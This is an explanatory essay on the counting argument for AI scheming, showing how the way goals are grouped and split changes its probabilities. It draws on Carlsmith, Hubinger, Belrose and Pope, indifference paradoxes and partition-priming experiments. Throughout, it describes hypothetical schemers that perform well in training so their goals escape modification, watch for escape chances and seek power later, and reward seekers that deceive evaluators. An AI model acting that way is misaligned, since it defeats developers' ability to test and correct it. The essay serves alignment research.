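# How the way goals are individuated changes counting arguments about AI scheming

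## What the counting argument for scheming counts

A model is scheming if it performs well in training to gain power later, for a goal that extends beyond the training episode. Such a model, called a schemer, would pass its developers' tests for as long as failing them could set it back, so the developers would learn little from the tests about what it wants. Some researchers think that ordinary training could produce a schemer without anyone intending it. One of their main reasons, known as the counting argument, is that a great many goals would give a model a motive to scheme, while only a few would lead it to perform equally well without scheming.

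A counting argument is an inference from "more possible models have property X" to "the trained model probably has property X". The alignment researchers Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger gave early versions of the counting argument for scheming. Later writers refer back to the version in Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

### How training arrives at a model

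A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings called weights. Developers improve the weights by gradient descent. Software runs the network on a batch of examples, scores the result, calculates for every weight which small change would have raised the score, makes all those changes at once, and repeats. The usual form, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), draws the batches at random. A large training run may well take more than a million steps. Advanced systems typically learn first to predict text and then go through reinforcement learning, in which a person, another model or an automatic test gives each of the model's actions a numerical reward. The update then makes highly rewarded actions more likely. When researchers write that SGD "selects" a model, they mean that training ends with that model, not that anyone compares candidates and picks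 one.

Reward alone cannot distinguish two models that want different things but act alike throughout training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a robot whose network contains a circuit that makes it more likely to grab trash when trash is in view. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens that circuit, whether or not the circuit represents reward, tidiness, or anything else a person might name as the robot's goal.

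An experiment that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published on its Alignment Science Blog shows the same gap with cheese. The researchers had two models each read synthetic documents about the principles it should follow. One set of documents attributed certain cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other attributed them to pro-American values. Both models then received the same fine-tuning (a later, narrower round of training) on those cheese preferences, and each generalised towards the value in its own documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) repeated the procedure on six models, as closely as the available data and code allowed, and the results varied a lot between models. In three of the six, the models that had read the American documents were more pro-American without the cheese fine-tuning than with it, so the documents alone probably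 caused much of the effect. Still, if the same cheese data are compatible with either value, they do not determine which value a model has.

When several models fit the training data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one training produces. Machine-learning researchers call these other influences inductive biases, and the standard example is a tendency towards simpler solutions. Carlsmith points out that simplicity could matter in two ways. A simpler goal might take up fewer weights and leave more of them free for earning reward, or SGD might favour simple models even when the reward is equal. Much of the dispute about scheming is about what to believe while these biases remain poorly understood.

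### Four kinds of model that earn high reward

Carlsmith's running example is a model that is rewarded for collecting gold coins during an episode. He defines an episode as the period over which training actively pushes the model to care about consequences. Training does not penalise the model for ignoring everything that happens afterwards. He describes four kinds of model that could do well in this training.

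A training saint values for its own sake exactly what training rewards, in this case getting gold coins on the episode. A misgeneralized non-training-gamer has learned a similar goal, such as getting gold things in general, because coins were the only gold things around during training. One could tell them apart by putting both models somewhere with gold cupcakes that are easier to reach than the coins. The training saint would still go for the coins, while the other model would take the cupcakes and lose reward.

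Neither of those models aims at the reward process itself, but a reward-on-the-episode seeker does. It understands how its training works and collects coins because it wants the reward they bring. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who simply loves good performance reviews. A schemer is more like an employee who wants good reviews because they need the raise to buy a house one day. The schemer's final goal lies beyond the episode and may have nothing to do with gold. For example, it might want as many paperclips as possible in the long run, and collect coins now because it expects high reward to leave it, or other AIs, with more power later.

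The usual explanation for why reward would lead to power is that training alters models that score badly. In a toy case that Carlsmith borrows from Hubinger and colleagues, developers train a robot to go to place A, but the robot wants to go to place B. If it heads for B during training, the updates will change its goal. So it goes to A until the updates stop, then goes to B.

All four models collect the coins. The saint, the lover of gold things and the reward seeker are non-schemers, but they are not necessarily safe, because a model that wants only reward may well deceive its evaluators to get it. Carlsmith treats these pure types as a simplification and expects real systems to mix the motives.

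### The argument and its two versions

Carlsmith considers only models that get high reward, and then reasons roughly as follows:

1. The non-schemers need fairly specific goals. A saint has to value gold coins on the episode, a misgeneralized model has to value something that goes very closely with them, and a reward seeker has to value reward on the episode.
2. A schemer can have any of a very wide range of goals that reach beyond the episode, provided that scheming is a good strategy for achieving them.
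3. In this sense there are more schemers that perform well in training than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, one should expect SGD to select a schemer.

Carlsmith's argument considers only models that get high reward, which makes it better than the cruder argument it descends from. The cruder argument holds that most possible goals are bad, so training will probably produce a bad one. The same reasoning would imply that nobody can build a car, since most arrangements of car parts are not cars. Carlsmith grants that training will find models that score well, but he worries that most of those models may be schemers.

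The argument depends heavily on the proviso in the second premise. Scheming might not protect a model's goals, because training could keep changing them however well the model scores. Or the power might come too late, or be too unlikely, to be worth the trouble. Carlsmith discusses these doubts at length, and each would shrink the set of goals for which scheming makes sense. Even if the proviso holds, the step from the third premise to the conclusion, from a number of models to a probability, still needs a justification.

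What Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument takes that step directly. On its most natural reading, it assumes that every model in the count earns the same reward and is equally favored by SGD's inductive biases, so training is equally likely to produce any of them. Let the counting ratio *r* be the number of schemer goals divided by the number of non-schemer ones. If each goal is equally likely, the probability of a schemer is *r*/(1 + *r*). A ratio of 1 gives 50%, and a ratio of 99 gives 99%.

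Someone who doubts that SGD is equally likely to select each model can still argue that each should get the same probability, because nobody knows which ones SGD favours. Carlsmith is not convinced by this either, because schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that could matter to SGD. For instance, a schemer has to work out that getting reward now serves its goals later, and watch for chances to escape, and this extra reasoning may reduce its performance. If SGD favours or disfavours schemers as a class, the number of possible schemers is a poor guide to whether SGD will select one, just as the number of restaurants serving each cuisine is a poor guide to where someone with a favourite cuisine will eat.

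He also uses an invented example to show how little a lopsided count may mean. In it, there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred extra steps are enough to cancel the ratio, which is very few in a run of a million. This only helps if training pushes against schemers, and the ratio stays the same if training pushes neither way.

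Carlsmith endorses a version of the counting argument that he calls hazy. It holds that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong account of why training would avoid them all. The number of goals still matters, because it is what makes scheming worth taking seriously. A model might also game its training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, but Carlsmith doesn't give that possibility comparable weight, since hardly any goals would lead to it. He doesn't try to turn the number of goals into a formula. He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", and wonders whether scheming seems plausible to him partly because the people around him discuss it so much.

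Still, Carlsmith thinks that some version of the counting argument underlies most of the other arguments for expecting schemers. Training might find a schemer's goal early, or find one close to the model's existing goal, or find an especially simple one, and the reason to expect any of these is that so many goals would lead a model to scheme. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level model that understands its situation and was trained with the standard methods of 2023, though he says the number comes from his gut.

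The argument is still used. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists it among the considerations that favour schemers over "fitness-seekers", a broader class that includes reward seekers. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes the schemer's long-term goal as "almost-arbitrary". The earlier essay qualifies its claim by saying that there are vastly more schemers "in some sense". One reader objected in the comments that counting arguments are invalid unless they rest on an account of which networks training tends to produce.

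### What it takes to count goals

The hedge "in some sense" is fair, because it is unclear what the units are. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that the space of possible goals "isn't very well-defined" and seems to be infinite, so the argument needs a measure rather than a count. A measure is a rule for assigning sizes to sets. A one-metre stick and a two-metre stick both contain infinitely many points, so counting points can't show that the second is bigger, but length, which is a measure, makes it twice as big. Goals have no obvious equivalent of length. Carlsmith adds that a real computer allows only finitely many settings of a network's weights, so a literal count is available if necessary, though it would count weight settings instead of goals.

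The fallback on ignorance is an old idea in probability theory, which John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference in 1921. Under this principle, alternatives should get equal probability when there is no known reason to expect one rather than another. John Norton's *Problems for Probability*, a set of teaching notes on the paradoxes that follow from the principle, begins with Keynes's example of a book that one has not yet seen. Someone who knows nothing about the cover has as much reason to expect red as not red, so each gets a probability of one half.

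Applying the principle first requires a partition, which divides the possibilities into cells that do not overlap and together cover everything. "Red" and "not red" form a partition of the book's possible colours, but "red" and "blue" do not, because the cover could be green.

Partitions also differ in how finely they divide the possibilities. Norton imagines two coins on display. One can list three outcomes (no heads, one head, two heads) or four, by distinguishing which coin shows the single head. Giving each outcome equal probability makes the chance of exactly one head one third on the coarser list and one half on the finer. Most people feel sure that the finer list is right because, Norton argues, they know how tossed coins behave. If a collector had laid the coins out to show both sides, exactly one head would be almost certain, and both lists would put its probability too low.

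Counting goals is difficult even before we choose a grain, because it is often unclear whether two descriptions pick out one goal or two. A rule of goal individuation settles this. Suppose one visitor to a town wants to climb its tallest tower and another wants to climb the cathedral tower, which happens to be the tallest. They have the same goal if we compare where they end up, but different goals if we compare what each would do if the town built a taller tower.

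In Carlsmith's classification, the number of schemers and the number of non-schemers in the counting ratio both depend on what counts as one goal. A model that wants paperclips and a model that wants steel paperclips could be two schemers or two descriptions of one. Among the non-schemers, a reward seeker might care about the sensor readings, the evaluator's verdict or the number stored in a database. Carlsmith puts all of these under a single heading, though he expects that they could behave very differently outside training. He also doubts that a training process has a single privileged "specified goal", because the answer depends on where one draws the line around the reward process.

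## How splitting and merging possibilities changes a probability

Suppose someone sorts a trained model's possible goals into cells, *a* of them aligned and *m* misaligned, and gives every cell the same probability. The probability of a misaligned goal is then *m*/(*a* + *m*). A colleague thinks this list is too coarse and splits each misaligned cell into *k* parts, so that wanting paperclips becomes wanting steel paperclips, wanting brass ones, and so on. If she then gives every cell on the new list the same probability, the probability of a misaligned goal becomes *km*/(*a* + *km*). She has multiplied the ratio of misaligned to aligned cells by *k* without learning anything about the model.

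With two aligned cells and three misaligned ones, the original list gives a probability of misalignment of 3/5, or 60%. Splitting each misaligned cell into four raises it to 12/14, about 86%, and splitting each into a hundred raises it to about 99%. Splitting the aligned cells instead lowers the probability. Splitting every cell into *k* parts changes nothing, because *k* cancels, so splitting changes the probability only when one side is split more finely than the other.

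### How to reach any probability

If there are *a* aligned cells and *m* misaligned ones, someone who can split both kinds freely can make the misaligned share of cells any fraction *r*/*s* strictly between 0 and 1. They can do this by splitting each aligned cell into *m*(*s* − *r*) parts and each misaligned cell into *ar* parts. This gives *am*(*s* − *r*) aligned cells and *amr* misaligned ones, for a total of *ams*, so the misaligned share is *amr*/*ams* = *r*/*s*.

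Suppose we want the same two aligned and three misaligned cells to give a 1/10 probability of misalignment. Splitting each aligned cell into 3 × 9 = 27 parts and each misaligned cell into 2 × 1 = 2 parts gives 54 aligned cells and 6 misaligned ones, so 6 of the 60 cells are misaligned. For a probability of 9/10, we split each aligned cell into 3 parts and each misaligned cell into 18, which gives 6 aligned cells and 54 misaligned ones. Splitting can produce any fraction between 0 and 1, but not 0 or 1 themselves, because some cells of each kind always remain.

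The word "freely" matters here, but it is not much of a restriction for goals. Carlsmith groups several goals under the single heading of reward seekers, and each could be divided again by date, machine or evaluator. Some of these divisions look artificial, but excluding them requires a rule for telling artificial divisions from real ones, and the probability then depends on that rule at least as much as on the counting.

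### Regrouping with the weights held fixed

Splitting a cell doesn't by itself change the probability of misaligned goals. If each of the five original cells has probability 1/5 and someone divides the paperclip cell into four kinds of paperclip, the four parts share that 1/5, equally or not. The total for misaligned goals is still 3/5, because the probabilities of cells that don't overlap add up. The problem arises when someone replaces the old probabilities with equal ones for every cell on the new list, which can change the total.

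Counting possibilities works when something other than the list determines how probable each one is. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay against the counting argument for scheming, one reader compared a lottery with a biased coin. Most lottery tickets lose, so any given ticket will probably lose. This inference works because every ticket has the same chance. With a coin of unknown bias, almost every possible value for the bias is wrong, but after 600 heads in 1,000 flips one can be very confident that the true value is close to 0.6. Another reader replied that one can still count if one multiplies each number by its relative probability. That is correct, but a count of goals doesn't supply those probabilities.

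The equal probabilities in the strict counting argument come either from an assumption about SGD or from ignorance. An assumption about SGD is a factual claim, and it can't be true of both lists above, since training cannot have both a 60% and an 86% chance of producing a misaligned model. If the probabilities come from ignorance, no fact settles which list to use, which gives rise to the old paradoxes about the principle of indifference.

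### Book covers and coins

If we are indifferent between red and not red, the cover of Keynes's unseen book has a probability of one half of being red. Norton, following Keynes, applies the same reasoning to black and to blue, and each also gets a probability of one half. The cover can be at most one of these colors, so the three probabilities should add up to no more than 1, but they add up to 3/2.

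Each of these answers is consistent on its own, but they contradict each other because each question partitions the possibilities differently. Asking about red groups black and blue together as "not red", while asking about black puts red into "not black". Someone who uses a single list of four options (red, black, blue and any other colour) gives each a probability of 1/4 and avoids the contradiction. But someone who knows nothing about the book has no reason to prefer that list to "red" and "not red".

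The same thing can happen when the possibilities form a continuous range, as visible colours do, and there are no cells to split. If equal ranges of wavelength get equal probability, light between 400 and 500 nanometres is as probable as light between 600 and 700. But the first range spans about 150 terahertz of frequency and the second about 70, so if equal ranges of frequency get equal probability, the first is more than twice as probable. This case is closer to the problem with goals if, as Carlsmith suspects, the space of goals is infinite and needs a measure.

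In Norton's example of two displayed coins, splitting one possibility changes the probability of another. If all the listed possibilities are treated as equally likely, splitting "one head" in two lowers the probability of two heads from 1/3 to 1/4. Always using the most finely divided list would settle which probability to use here, but Norton argues that such a list does not always exist.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap named these two ways of listing outcomes in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). A state description specifies the properties of each individual, for example that the left coin shows heads and the right one tails. A structure description specifies only how many individuals have each property, for example one head and one tail. The two coins have four state descriptions and three structure descriptions.

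The choice also affects what someone can learn about one coin from seeing the other. Suppose they see that the left coin shows heads and want the probability that the right one does too. With equal weights on the four state descriptions, heads on the left has probability 1/2 and two heads has probability 1/4, so the answer is (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2. With equal weights on the three structure descriptions, two heads has probability 1/3, and the 1/3 for one head is split between its two arrangements, 1/6 each. Heads on the left then has probability 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, so the answer is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3.

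The gap grows with more coins. After ten heads in a row, equal weights on structure descriptions put the probability of another head at 11/12, while equal weights on state descriptions leave it at 1/2, however long the run. Carnap preferred structure descriptions because equal weights on state descriptions make it impossible to learn from experience. Here the coarser list gives more sensible results, so a finer list is not always better. Similarly, a safety researcher who gave equal probability to every possible record of passes and failures on a series of tests would still put a model's chance of passing the next test at one half after it had passed a thousand.

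### Dice and the goals of AI systems

Belrose and Pope use partition dependence to argue against the counting argument. They begin with coins and dice, where equal weighting seems most obviously right, and point out that it works because people make coins and dice to behave that way. A falling die turns about three axes and could in principle stop in any orientation. Equal weights over all orientations would make it almost certain to stop at a tilt, but dice almost never do. Merging possibilities also causes trouble. If the only two possibilities are that an event happens or that it doesn't, equal weighting gives every event a probability of 50%.

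Keynes's principle only covers cases of ignorance, and anyone who has handled dice knows why they don't balance on a corner, so the die is not quite a counterexample. But the example suggests that people are confident in the list of six outcomes because of what they know about dice, and nobody knows anything comparable about a list of possible AI goals.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the strict argument fails, and that the hazy one does too because, in their view, it applies the same principle to an ill-defined set of "ways". They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Partition dependence is a reason to distrust the count, but it can't justify so low an estimate, because if regrouping can turn 60% into 10%, it can also turn 60% into 90%. The estimate has to rest on their other claims, mainly that the inductive biases of neural networks work against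 scheming.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an online essay, makes a similar point with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Someone draws an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draws a chord at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if they pick its endpoints at random, 1/2 if they pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if they pick its midpoint at random inside the circle. "At random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw the chord. The essay compares a count of AI goals to a Mercator map, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa.

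One reader objected that goals friendly to humans take up very little of the space of goals under almost every way of laying it out. The author replied that this is "just a counting argument about counting arguments", which seems logically correct. Claiming that almost all partitions favour misaligned goals requires a way of weighting partitions, and the splitting recipe produces a partition that gives a probability of 10% for every one that gives 90%.

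Still, the reader's objection has some force. The reader argued that friendly goals only come out likely if one builds a lot of very specific information into the weights, and most people would probably agree that some partitions are more contrived than others. The reader also asked whether ignorance means a 50% chance that a superintelligent AI spends its time making catgirls. The author said no, and preferred not to give any number when so little is known. The author added that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce something with legs, yet a selection process that reliably produces legs is not hard to find. By the end of the exchange, the author had accepted that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train these systems.

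### How wording shifts people's estimates

Few people who find scheming plausible have listed possible goals and given each one equal weight. They are more likely to have a feeling that it could happen in many ways. But psychologists have found that intuitive estimates also depend on how the possibilities are divided.

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked some participants for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The two questions mean the same thing, but the first brings to mind two possibilities, that Sunday is hottest and that it isn't, while the second brings to mind seven, one for each day. As the researchers expected, estimates shifted towards 1/2 with the first wording and towards 1/7 with the second. Of the 94 students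 who answered this question and two similar ones, 49% of those given the wording that suggests many possibilities divided the probability equally among them (giving 1/7 for Sunday), compared with 19% of those given the yes-or-no wording.

The researchers tested whether the many-way wording makes every event sound less likely by asking 42 people how likely it was that the warmest day of the week would be a weekday. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so thinking of seven possibilities should raise the estimate. The average was higher with the many-way wording, at 72% compared with 61% for the other. Another 73 people read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the applicant's chance of a job offer. In the last study, 144 people chose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $50 if one particular company's shares rose more that day than those of any of the other 29 companies in the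 Dow Jones index. The bet would be worth $25 on average at a probability of 1/2, and less than $2 at 1/30.

The original groups were small. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated most of the studies with 603 American adults, who each answered every question. The table gives median estimates, except in the last row, which gives the share of people who took the bet. In each pair, the yes-or-no wording comes first. Fox and Rottenstreich did not report medians for the first three questions.

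| Question | Equal-shares answers | Fox and Rottenstreich | Ding and Feldman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 1/2, 1/7 | – | 24%, 15% |
| A named team wins a seven-team lacrosse title | 1/2, 1/7 | – | 20%, 15% |
| A named share rises most out of 30 | 1/2, 1/30 | – | 10%, 5% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 1/2, 5/7 | 69%, 71% | 60%, 71% |
| The applicant gets the job | 1/2, 1/10 | 40%, 23% | 70%, 50% |
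| Takes the $50 bet | 1/2, 1/30 | 23%, 11% | 21%, 24% |

Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful. Estimates moved in the expected direction for the weather, lacrosse and job questions, though the lacrosse result passed only one of their two main statistical tests. The weather effect was a little under half its original size, and the job effect was close to the original. They found no reliable effect for the share price or the bet. However, people who saw the share price question first did give higher estimates with the yes-or-no wording (22% on average, against 14%), so answering several such questions in a row might weaken the effect. This was a follow-up analysis, though, and one of its two tests fell short of the threshold they had set.

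The wording affects people's estimates but doesn't determine them, since many people also seem to supply their own partition. On the Sunday question, 34% of people given the yes-or-no wording still answered within five percentage points of 1/7, compared with 48% of those given the many-way wording.

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) reports five studies that found this bias for both separate events and continuous quantities. The bias was weaker in participants who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, which develops methods for eliciting such probabilities, still showed it. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

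*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023), a mathematical model of how people judge probabilities, gives a similar explanation. In the model, a person combines a limited number of mental samples with a prior that treats all the alternatives alike. Suppose the prior counts as one sample for each alternative, and someone thinks of four weeks, in one of which Sunday was the hottest day. With two alternatives in mind, the estimate is (1 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 33%, by the same calculation that gave 11/12 after ten heads. With seven, it is (1 + 1)/(4 + 7), or about 18%. If Sunday was hottest in 25 weeks out of 100, the two estimates are about 25% and 24%, so the partition hardly matters.

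Money and experience don't seem to remove the bias either. Sonnemann, Camerer, Fox and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, looked for it in the prices of bets, where traders who spot a mistake can profit from it. According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, they found it in laboratory experiments, in markets among traders at major financial institutions and in nine years of horse-racing data. The two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that when people give a range of probabilities instead of a single number, the upper and lower ends of the range also depend on the partition.

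None of these experiments was about AI, so applying them to scheming is a guess, but the conditions for the effect seem to be present. People have little direct evidence about the goals of future models, and those following the counting argument picture many kinds of schemer and only a few kinds of non-schemer. Similarly, thinking of the separate days in the weekday question raised the estimate because most days are weekdays. The higher estimate was also more accurate, since each day is about equally likely to be the warmest. Nobody knows whether wanting paperclips and wanting staples are also about equally likely, so a strong feeling that there are "lots of ways" to be a schemer may reflect little more than how finely someone has divided up the schemers' goals.

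Carlsmith's own estimate might be open to the same worry. Equal weights on his four kinds of model would give schemers 25%, which matches his gut figure. This may well be a coincidence, since he works through many considerations before giving the number. But a reader who gave equal weights to only two kinds of model, schemers and everything else, would have started from 50%.

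## Counting misaligned goals one by one and aligned goals as one

If we count each misaligned goal separately but count all aligned goals as one, most goals on our list will be misaligned, whatever training does. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay made the counting argument in almost exactly this form, writing that the list of goals that starts with "AARDVARK" and "ABACUS" is much longer than the list whose only member is "HELPFULNESS".

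The second list is open to dispute, because a model could be helpful to its user, to its developer or to everyone its actions affect, and these goals differ at least as much as wanting aardvarks differs from wanting anteaters. But the commenter also had a mechanism in mind, a program that contains the words "The goal is" followed by whatever random data happens to be in the computer's memory. If goals arise like this, hardly any of them will be helpfulness, because random data will hardly ever spell that word. The length of the first list then matters because the data is random, so the argument depends on whether training sets a model's goal in anything like this way.

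### Christs, Luthers and Pascals

Hubinger (2022) gives a fuller count in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the transcript of a talk to AI safety researchers. The talk uses an analogy, which Hubinger credits to Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people to follow the Bible and three kinds of people follow it perfectly.

Jesus Christ follows the Bible because he already wants everything that God wants. He stands for a model with the intended goal built in, which Hubinger calls internally aligned. Martin Luther follows the Bible because he wants to do whatever it says, and he studies it closely to find out what that is. He stands for a corrigibly aligned model, whose goal is a pointer to something in the world that tells it what to do, such as a person's instructions. Blaise Pascal would rather be doing mathematics, but he follows the Bible because he thinks he may go to hell if he disobeys.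 He stands for a deceptively aligned model, or schemer.

Hubinger assumes that training is so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Christs, Luthers and Pascals then all behave identically in training. He counts essentially one Christ, because there is only one way to want exactly what God wants. There are several Luthers, because a Luther can point to the Bible in different ways, or to different copies of it. There are a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything, as long as he cares about it in the long term and expects punishment for disobeying.

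Hubinger uses the count as a first estimate of how much information it takes to pick out each kind of model. Picking out a class that fills half the space takes one bit, and picking out one that fills a quarter takes two. If there were 1,024 Pascals for every Christ, picking out a Pascal would take ten fewer bits than picking out a Christ. Hubinger describes developers as some number of bits "underwater", meaning that they have to add that much selection before training favours an aligned model. He thinks ten bits might be manageable and 10,000 would be far worse, and he doesn't know which is closer to the truth. If the bits came only from a list of goals, dividing each Pascal's goal into 1,024 variants would put developers another ten bits underwater without any change to the training.

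The count also uses a different rule for each kind of person. Any two models with God's values count as one Christ, however they work inside. Two Luthers count separately if they rely on different copies of the Bible, even if the copies have identical texts and the two men always act the same way. As with the two visitors and the cathedral tower, there is a reason to separate them, since they would act differently if someone altered one of the copies. Hubinger imagines a Luther who relies on a forgery. But if Luthers can be counted separately because of what they would do in unusual circumstances, it is hard to see why Christs can't be.

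### Only one saint

A reader of the transcript raised a version of this problem. Hubinger defined a Christ as an AI that makes the same decisions as the person it copies, for the same reasons. The reader instead wanted an AI that could handle situations the reader would struggle to understand, and that would make the decisions the reader would like to make, which aren't always the ones the reader does make.

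Hubinger agreed that he had perhaps put the point too strongly. He meant a model that has essentially the same objective as its developer but may be much better at understanding the world and planning. He still thought there was "approximately only one of those", because the objective has to match exactly. The reader replied that there are several ways to extrapolate a person's values, though far fewer than ways to be deceptive.

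A model's goals can match a developer's values exactly only if those values are definite. Suppose a developer has never decided whether an AI should tell a frightened patient how bad the odds are. A model that would tell the patient and a model that would wait for the patient to ask both match her values as well as any model could. Unless there is a fact about what she would have decided, there are at least two perfectly aligned goals, and each further question she has left open could double the number.

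Still, the asymmetry in Hubinger's count partly reflects a real effect of training. He says elsewhere in the talk that a model could learn to do whatever a certain person says, whatever the person in a certain chair says, or whatever "Bob the head of the company" says. These pointers agree as long as Bob sits in that chair. He compares the model to a duckling that takes the first thing it sees for its mother, and so mistakes a human for its mother if a human raises it. If training is varied enough, a model with the wrong pointer will eventually do the wrong thing and lose reward. But a Pascal who wants stamps does as well in training as a Pascal who wants paperclips, so training removes variety among the aligned models but not among the Pascals. This is a good reason to expect fewer Luthers than Pascals, though the Luthers and Christs who remain can still disagree about situations that didn't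 come up in training.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected to the figure of one for a different reason during the debate about Belrose and Pope's essay. Hubinger had said that the counting arguments he likes were always about parameterizations, meaning particular settings of a network's weights. Turner asked how there could then be "only one saint", since many settings produce the same behaviour, and uncountably many do if a weight can take any real value. Hubinger answered that he had been explaining the argument at a very high level in a talk. He also denied that the number was uncountable. He said it is countably infinite if one counts programs written as strings of bits of any length, and finite under the priors he prefers, which limit total computation.

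Counting parameterizations has its own difficulties, but none of the resulting counts is one. There is a single saint, meaning an aligned model, only if we count goals and treat all models with the same goal as one, however they are built.

### One list, four probabilities

Carlsmith doesn't count the goals for any of his four kinds of model, so the counts below are invented. The first row has one training saint, three misgeneralized models, one reward seeker and 95 schemers. The other rows regroup the same possibilities, and the last column gives every entry in the row equal weight.

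| How one counts | Saints | Misgeneralized | Reward seekers | Schemers | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal on the first list | 1 | 3 | 1 | 95 | 95% |
| Every class once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| Saints in 20 variants | 20 | 3 | 1 | 95 | 95/119, about 80% |
| All schemers as one | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/6, about 17% |

Someone could defend the first row by saying that SGD is equally likely to produce any of the 100 goals. Hubinger's argument partly supports this. He says that once a model is scheming, its reward no longer depends on what it wants, so gradient descent has little tendency to change its goal. If so, it seems fair to divide the schemers' probability equally among paperclips, stamps and the other misaligned goals, at least until we know which goals models tend to pick up early in training. But this doesn't show that each of those goals is as likely as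 the saint's, because the saint's reward does depend on its goal.

The second row suits someone who thinks that the differences between the classes, such as the extra planning a schemer has to do, have the most influence on which model SGD produces. If nobody knows which class SGD is most likely to produce, we might as well give each class the same probability.

For the third row, suppose developers train a model to be helpful instead of to collect coins. It could take its values from the user, the developer, the public or everyone its actions affect, and there might be five noticeably different ways to trade off honesty against kindness. That makes 4 × 5 = 20 variants. Each could have one of three scopes, caring only about the task, also about the side effects of its own work, or about any problem it notices. This makes 60 variants and lowers the probability of a schemer to 95/159, about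 60%.

If a saint must value exactly what training rewards, at most one of the 20 variants is a saint. The other 19 then belong with the misgeneralized models, and the counts become 1, 22, 1 and 95. The probability of a schemer is still 95/119, because saints and misgeneralized models are both non-schemers. The reclassification only affects comparisons between aligned and misaligned models, but it changes those greatly, because 19 goals move from aligned to misaligned.

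Reward seekers could also count as more than one entry. When an audience member asked Hubinger whether a model could simply point to its reward, he replied that there are many ways to understand the reward signal. It might be the result of a mathematical function, or the value stored in certain transistors. Someone who divides the non-schemers' goals like this should probably ask the same questions about the schemers' goals. Schemers may or may not still outnumber the rest after that.

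Three is also a low count for the misgeneralized models, since a great many goals would have coincided with collecting coins throughout training. Counting 950 of them instead of three lowers the probability of a schemer to about 9%. Few people would take that count seriously, and an experiment mentioned in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay suggests why. An AI trained on a video game whose coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level learned to go right and ignored the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in only a couple of percent of the training episodes, the AI learned to go for the coin, even though astronomically many strange goals would also have fitted those episodes.

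Treating all schemers as one, as in the fourth row, makes some sense because they all have the same plan, and developers watching them in training couldn't tell a schemer that wants stamps from one that wants paperclips. However, developers couldn't tell either of them from a saint, so a rule that merges models because they behave alike in training would merge all four classes. The fourth row therefore needs a rule based on a model's immediate plans, regardless of its final goal. If we accept such a rule and also divide the saints into 20, the probability of a schemer is 1/25, or 4%.

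### Weighting the classes before the goals

The first two rows of the table correspond to the two ways of giving equal weights in Carlsmith's restaurant analogy. In the analogy, Bob might like Mexican, Chinese or Thai food best, and his area has ten Chinese restaurants, four Thai ones and one Mexican one. If every restaurant is equally likely, the chance that he eats Mexican food is 1/15, or about 7%. Since we don't know Bob's taste, Carlsmith is tempted to move closer to giving each cuisine an equal probability of 1/3.

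Applying this to models gives a two-level prior, where a prior is a set of probabilities held before looking at the evidence. We divide the probability equally among *K* classes, then divide each class's share equally among its *n* members, so each member gets 1/(*Kn*). With the counts in the first row of the table, the single saint gets 1/4 and each of the 95 schemer goals gets 1/380. If we now divide the saint into 20 variants, each variant gets 1/80 and the schemers keep their 1/4, because splitting a goal within a class no longer changes the other classes' shares.

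The number of classes still matters. Schemers get 1/4 with Carlsmith's four kinds of model and 1/3 with Hubinger's Christs, Luthers and Pascals. Splitting Carlsmith's schemers into those that want power for themselves and those that want it for other AIs makes five classes, two of which scheme, so schemers get 2/5. These differences are much smaller than the ones in the table, mainly because people who sort models into classes usually stop at a handful, though the method doesn't require them to. Hubinger says that his three classes aren't the only possibilities, and a writer who distinguished 50 types of schemer would get a result close to the one in the table's first row.

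Carlsmith thinks the number of restaurants still matters, because a cuisine with more restaurants will vary more in quality. If Bob is looking for the best meal in town, the ten Chinese restaurants have ten chances of serving it. Similarly, if there are a great many schemer goals, one of them might happen to be unusually easy for SGD to find. This only works if the members of a class vary. A restaurant doesn't get a second chance at serving the best meal by putting up a second sign, and splitting the goal of making paperclips into separate goals for steel and brass ones may be no different.

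A reasonable person could choose a probability between the results of the two methods. Averaging the first two rows gives a 60% probability of a schemer, and dividing the saint into 20 variants then lowers it to about 52%. This drop is half as large as the one the same division causes when every goal has equal weight, so averaging reduces the effect of how finely goals are divided but doesn't remove it.

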